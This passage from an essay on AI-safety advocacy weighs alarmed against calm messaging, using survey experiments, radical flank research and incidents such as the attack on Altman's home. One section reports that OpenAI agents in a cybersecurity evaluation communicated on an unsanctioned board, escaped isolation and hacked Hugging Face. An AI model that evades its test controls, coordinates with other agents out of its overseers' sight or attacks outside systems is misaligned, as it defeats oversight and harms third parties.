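A longer and blunter presentation can also change minds, at least among people who come to hear it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event about the book. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and Kestin, a physicist, then spent about 35 minutes drawing out his arguments and raising counterarguments. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

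The rise in the median exaggerates the change because respondents chose between broad ranges. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 respondents did not change their answer. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the study. Still, most of the parliamentarians García Martínez met were also newcomers, and nothing in the Harvard result suggests that stating the danger plainly puts newcomers off.

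In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Jobs came first, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

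Because participants had to choose, these scores measure only how a message did against the others, so a theme can come last and still persuade many people. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience. They acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and had not tested them on AI.

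Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, found much the same in a randomised trial reported in March 2026. The researchers measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about harms from AI, and gave each harm a score. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The scores are positions on an index, not percentages of readers who were ready to act. When the organisation sought money for its message experiments in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it said the main weakness of such research was that a message that works in a survey may not bring anyone to a meeting or a march.

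The AI harm that frightens people most may not be the one that moves them to act. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* (2026), research by Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Trippenbach and colleagues noticed a similar gap in their focus groups, where people cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely connected the risk to politics.

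It is unclear whether years of warnings have made the public more or less worried about loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern has held steady at about 60 per cent, citing a 2023 British government survey and a 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works. Some people in the field instead attribute to Seismic a finding that concern fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Differences in question wording could produce either pattern, so neither result is good evidence that the warnings have worked or backfired.

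### Subject, style and tone

The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, Trippenbach and colleagues, and Social Change Lab mainly compare messages on different topics. They show that a message about jobs mobilises more people than one about extinction, but they don't show whether a calm warning about extinction works better than an urgent one. An advocate of calm can therefore cite them as evidence for changing a message's topic, but not for softening its tone.

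*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in America, Britain and Australia read a short story about one AI risk, such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Both raised concern, but the stories with a victim raised it more. This is a problem for anyone who equates a measured message with figures and no human detail, and for people who warn about extinction, which has no past victims to describe. Vivid writing can also fail. One of the weakest messages tested by Trippenbach and colleagues was a first-person line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

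Researchers could test the effect of tone separately from content. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment in which Ganga Shreedhar and two colleagues, working with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, advertised local climate events to more than 350,000 Facebook users. Some advertisements used an urgent appeal and others a polite request. A similar trial on AI could make the same claim about extinction in every version and vary only the tone.

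Even that trial would test citizens, whose position differs from that of a legislator deciding whether to back a bill. Results from the public matter most to the outside game, which needs many people to act. They affect the inside game indirectly, since parliamentarians engage more readily with subjects their constituents care about, according to García Martínez.

### Do experts lose credibility by campaigning?

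Advocates of calm often assume that experts who campaign or show fear will lose the trust that makes people listen to them. Climate scientists have argued over the same question for years. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (2026) describes the worry that activism could damage the reputation for impartiality that gives scientists their influence, and that the long-term harm could exceed any immediate gain.

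The best-known experiment gives only limited support to this fear. In 2017 Kotcher and colleagues found that a climate scientist could generally advocate policies without losing credibility with the American public. *Advocacy* (2025), a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, notes that this held particularly for widely accepted measures such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions. The scientist did lose credibility when calling for more nuclear power plants.

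That exception is about what the speaker asks for, not the tone. If it carries over to AI, an expert who politely asks for a worldwide ban could lose more trust than one who sounds obviously alarmed but asks for safety testing.

Researchers have paid less attention to visible emotion. *Narratives of hope and concern?* (2025), a study of how climate scientists communicate, notes that little is known about how expressing personal views and feelings affects their credibility. The claim that experts lose their audience when they show fear is therefore still largely an assumption. Activism may also achieve less than its supporters hope. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) gave 2,856 Americans descriptions of an environmental scientist who endorsed or joined a protest. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, these descriptions did not reduce support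 for oil and gas drilling.

An expert messenger may matter less than García Martínez's method implies. In a 2025 online experiment on AI's energy use, the economist Abel Brodeur found that negative messages raised support for regulation, but it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. The CAIS list may still have an effect that a single scientist does not, because it includes the heads of companies that profit from AI, and people tend to believe a warning more readily when it seems to go against the speaker's interest.

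### After the Hugging Face break-in

García Martínez jokes that one robot doing a backflip gives people a better sense of what is coming than any polished pitch. Advocates gained a more alarming example in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

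In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Suing a company commits officials to much more than signing a campaign statement does. But a lawsuit over one break-in doesn't show that Californian officials now fear extinction. As Segerie found with Mythos, an incident can alert officials to one kind of harm, but somebody still has to explain what it implies about more capable systems.

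The American research firm Engagious tested messages about AI on voters in July and August 2026. Focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women used dials to register their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence in favour of safety guardrails worked with all four groups. It starts with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. Next comes the Hugging Face incident, presented as a case of an AI escaping its test environment, hacking others and deceiving people, and only then future catastrophes.

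Focus groups are too small to show how many voters would respond this way, but the order makes sense given the larger experiments. It starts with the subjects that mobilise people and uses a real event to make the later danger less abstract. Trippenbach and colleagues hope policy will progress similarly, with anger about a harm such as chatbot-related suicides leading to safety testing, outside audits and liability rules that would also apply to catastrophic risks. They warn that policy could stop at parental controls for chatbots unless campaigners deliberately connect such harms to catastrophic risks.

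## Do protests and alarmed language make AI safety look fringe?

Advocates of calm worry about how people react to a warning, which message experiments measure, and also about how people judge those who give it. They argue that most officials and voters know little about AI safety, so they judge the whole field by its most alarmed members, and researchers who took no part in protests then find it harder to get meetings. This causal claim holds only if audiences lump moderates and radicals together and officials act on the bad impression.

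### Who holds this view

*Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 what mistakes the field had made. Four thought some people pushed views that were too extreme or weird. One complaint was that Eliezer Yudkowsky was too confident of disaster, and another was that PauseAI might put people off if it relied more on protest. David Krueger, who initiated the CAIS statement, instead thought the field was too scared of sensationalist language such as "AI might take over". He said such language gets attention and makes the concern clear.

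Three of the 17 interviewees objected to campaigning for a pause, and one supported it. The interviewer reports the reasons of the researcher Nora Belrose, who was worried about a pause's effects rather than how it would look. She thought it would force safety researchers to test their ideas on weak models, make progress more abrupt once it ended, and push development to places with looser rules. Those objections apply whatever tone campaigners use. Eight interviewees said the field was too insular, while four complained of extreme views. The sample was small and included nobody from MIRI, which several interviewees criticised.

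In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht says the AI safety field has two assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague but genuine support for regulation. He thinks a badly run popular movement could ruin both.

The experts would suffer because many people would first hear about AI safety through a protest. Opponents would focus on the movement's worst moments and trace its funding to donors who also fund respectable policy groups. Leicht says the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor, already badly damaged the field, though his fall was a much smaller story for AI safety than a visible protest movement would be.

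Public support would suffer if it began to look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht thinks this was because figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had convinced them that grassroots opposition was real. If safety donors had spent the previous year organising that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it. PauseAI took part, but Leicht thinks its contribution was too small compared with Bannon's to discredit the result. His example also supports the other side, since loud popular pressure won the vote.

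Much of Leicht's argument is about why a movement could fail even if it didn't look fringe. He argues that a movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, while experts keep changing their minds about which AI policies would help. A movement built around stopping at the level of GPT-4 would now have an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could track road deaths to see whether they were succeeding, but nobody can measure reductions in extinction risk. Leicht expects supporters to drift towards more popular grievances against technology companies. He would rather have narrow groups like Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material.

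By mid-2026 Leicht was more relaxed about radical groups. In *The Flood*, he wanted many separate safety organisations with different politics, and told donors who believed in pause campaigns to fund them. He now worried more about money concentrated in a few similar groups, which opponents could attack as a bloc. He also criticised Americans for Responsible Innovation, a professional advocacy group in Washington, for its campaign against Representative Lori Trahan, whose draft bill would have overridden many state AI laws. Like street protesters, the group used alarming imagery, ending one of its advertisements with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

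### The word "doomer"

The label "doomer" makes it easier to lump people together. Someone may put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent today and 15 per cent next year, after seeing new evidence. Critics of the word argue that it turns such an estimate into an identity. They draw on the essayist Paul Graham, who thought arguments about politics and religion go nowhere because people's views on them are part of their identity. The label may therefore make it harder for people to change their minds about the risk, whether they are known as doomers or define themselves against doomers.

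People also disagree about what the word means. Some reserve it for those who put the chance of catastrophe above about 80 per cent, while others use it much more loosely. On the loose definition, Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance at more than 10 per cent, belongs in the same category as Yudkowsky. The critics would prefer a literal description, such as "people who think catastrophe is more likely than not", even if it is longer.

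Advocates of calm cannot avoid the "doomer" label just by moderating their tone, because it is mostly other people who apply it. In 2025, David Sacks used it to dismiss forecasts about the pace of AI, regardless of how the forecasters expressed them.

### Outside pressure and the cost of secrecy

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, was repeatedly told that uncouth campaigners would upset relationships in Washington and make AI companies less cooperative. She replied in 2023 that working inside institutions and pressuring them from outside help each other. She drew on her earlier work in animal advocacy, where the Good Food Institute could celebrate Tyson Foods' investment in a clean meat startup while the Humane League attacked the meat producer on social media. In her experience, radical vegans made it easier for "the reasonable ones" to get into institutions.

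Elmore accepted that when the field was tiny and little known, one member's behaviour might have damaged everyone's reputation. She thought this danger was shrinking as more people formed their own opinions about extinction risk. She also thought insiders had their own image problem, because the public finds it hard to understand why anyone would help build a dangerous technology to protect people from it, and may conclude that insiders are insincere. Partisanship worried her most. If Donald Trump adopted the slogan "Pause AI", she wrote, his opponents might reject it overnight. She expected AI to become a partisan issue anyway, and hoped a broad coalition would limit the damage.

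Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued in April 2026 that the field had created distrust by working behind closed doors. A former Biden official had told Politico that Silicon Valley saw effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement funds much AI safety work, as slightly to the right of the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren, while the Washington left thought they were "the devil". In the field's absence from public debate, Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and investors, reported raising more than $75 million, and populists led the public backlash against AI. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, argued that Congress would legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that took part would shape the result.

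The history of the field supports part of this. Krueger recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until recently most academics dismissed researchers worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared the suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". There were hardly any protests at the time, so these academics were reacting to unfamiliar ideas and a closed community. The subject has since become popular in universities, and applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Campaigners began marching during the same period, which plainly did not stop the field from becoming popular. The obvious reason for its popularity is that AI has become more capable.

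### John Sherman and CAIS

John Sherman was a television and video producer in Baltimore who knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 Time article by Yudkowsky. CAIS later hired him as its director of public engagement. Just over two weeks later, clips surfaced from a podcast on which he had said that people should respond to the AI race by going to the companies' labs to "burn them down". CAIS parted ways with him and said that the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut down AI development once they learned that companies were risking their lives.

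CAIS evidently feared that one employee's words would damage the whole organisation. That is good evidence that moderates believe in guilt by association, but not that any legislator refused to meet CAIS because of the clips. Sherman had also talked about arson, which is very different from sounding frightened. An organisation could drop an employee for talking about arson and still encourage its other staff to speak emotionally about extinction.

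### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set an exterior gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters that morning. He had written about "our impending extinction", according to court documents reported by the Associated Press (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). Prosecutors allege he also carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

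Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026). His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. On 8 July, a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (Rodríguez, 2026). He also faces federal charges, the more serious of which carries between five and 20 years in prison (US Department of Justice, 2026).

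PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all other violence. Moreno-Gama had joined the group's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI found no explicit call to violence in them, although its moderators had once warned him about an ambiguous message. He had no role in the organisation and attended none of its events. Stop AI, a more confrontational group whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting when told it would.

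The argument over blame began within days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". His colleague Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers". Duffy adds in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Wolfe viewed Lehane's remarks more favorably after reading them in full.

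PauseAI replied that frightened people look for something to do, and that without peaceful movements they would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Transformer also noted that decades of climate activism, much of it about existential stakes, had not produced the violence one would expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. But Moreno-Gama had found two organised groups and, if the allegations are true, they did not restrain him, which is awkward for PauseAI's argument.

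A single case cannot settle whether warnings about extinction contributed to the attack. The court documents suggest that the accused man drew on these warnings, but very many people have heard them and attacked nobody. If the idea of extinction is itself dangerous, stating it calmly offers little protection. The CAIS statement, which Altman signed, presents that idea in very dry language.

The attack did show how readily the press connects a violent individual with a movement. Fortune's headline on the Associated Press report called the suspect an "AI doomer", and Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, described two "anti-AI groups with similar names" that were facing questions, although both had condemned the violence. It is much less clear that moderates lost access to officials. By mid-2026 Trahan and fellow Representative Jay Obernolte had presented a draft bill of nearly 300 pages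 that would have strengthened and funded the government's centre for AI standards. Congress was still listening, though some offices may have become warier.

### Small protests

The protests have been small. About 300 people marched in London in February 2026. The next month, Stop the AI Race, a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, even though Nate Soares and Elmore both spoke. Transformer described a crowd of mostly white men, some with signs that would have confused a passer-by. One sign demanded a pause from anyone who was not "consistently candid", which alluded to the reason OpenAI's board gave for briefly firing Altman in 2023.

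A gathering like this could look fringe to an official, but its small size and private jokes may contribute more to that impression than any display of fear. McCoy thinks talk of extinction will not get hundreds of people to a protest, but that talk of jobs, surveillance, children and data centres might. A larger crowd would look more like ordinary constituents, but it would also be more likely to cause the drift that Leicht fears.

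### Evidence from other movements

A movement's radical wing can raise or lower support for its moderate wing, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Doug McAdam, who studies social movements at Stanford, told Duffy that it was "not unusual" for a movement like this one to produce a radical flank, and that radical outbursts had sometimes made moderates more credible. Experiments on other causes support both the worry that radicals hurt a movement and the reply that they can help its moderates.

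Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) reports six experiments in which people read about protesters who used either milder methods or more extreme ones, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. The causes included animal rights and opposition to abortion. The extreme methods reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. Participants thought the extreme actions immoral and identified less with the protesters.

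*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested how a radical group's behavior affects support for a moderate group. It reports two experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate, with 2,772 participants in total. Both kept the moderate group the same and varied the radical one. When the radical group used tactics such as property destruction, participants saw the moderates as less radical by comparison, identified with them more and supported them more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

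The two sets of results are compatible, since a group that uses extreme tactics tends to lose support while a separate moderate group can gain it. They provide little evidence that a radical demand, such as MIRI's call to halt superintelligence, would make milder proposals look reasonable. They are also weak evidence about the effects of a lawful march with alarming placards, which is much milder than blocking a highway.

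Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with, and increase their support for, the moderate group Friends of the Earth. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50 to 53 per cent. The change is small, and because the study had no control group, other events could explain some of it.

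Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates whom the public sees as clearly distinct, but he doubts that the public would see AI safety groups with overlapping donors that way. His doubt is reasonable. British people have known Friends of the Earth for decades and can easily tell it from Just Stop Oil, but few voters could name CAIS, and Fortune had to explain the difference between PauseAI and Stop AI. Moderate groups therefore have a practical reason to keep their funding and staff separate from those of protest groups and to disown violence quickly.

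These studies all measured public opinion, while advocates of calm are mostly worried about officials. A minister's adviser who deals with the same few organisations every month can probably tell them apart better than a voter. But a bad impression could spread within days through the small circle of officials that Charbel-Raphael Segerie describes, and surveys of the public would not detect it.
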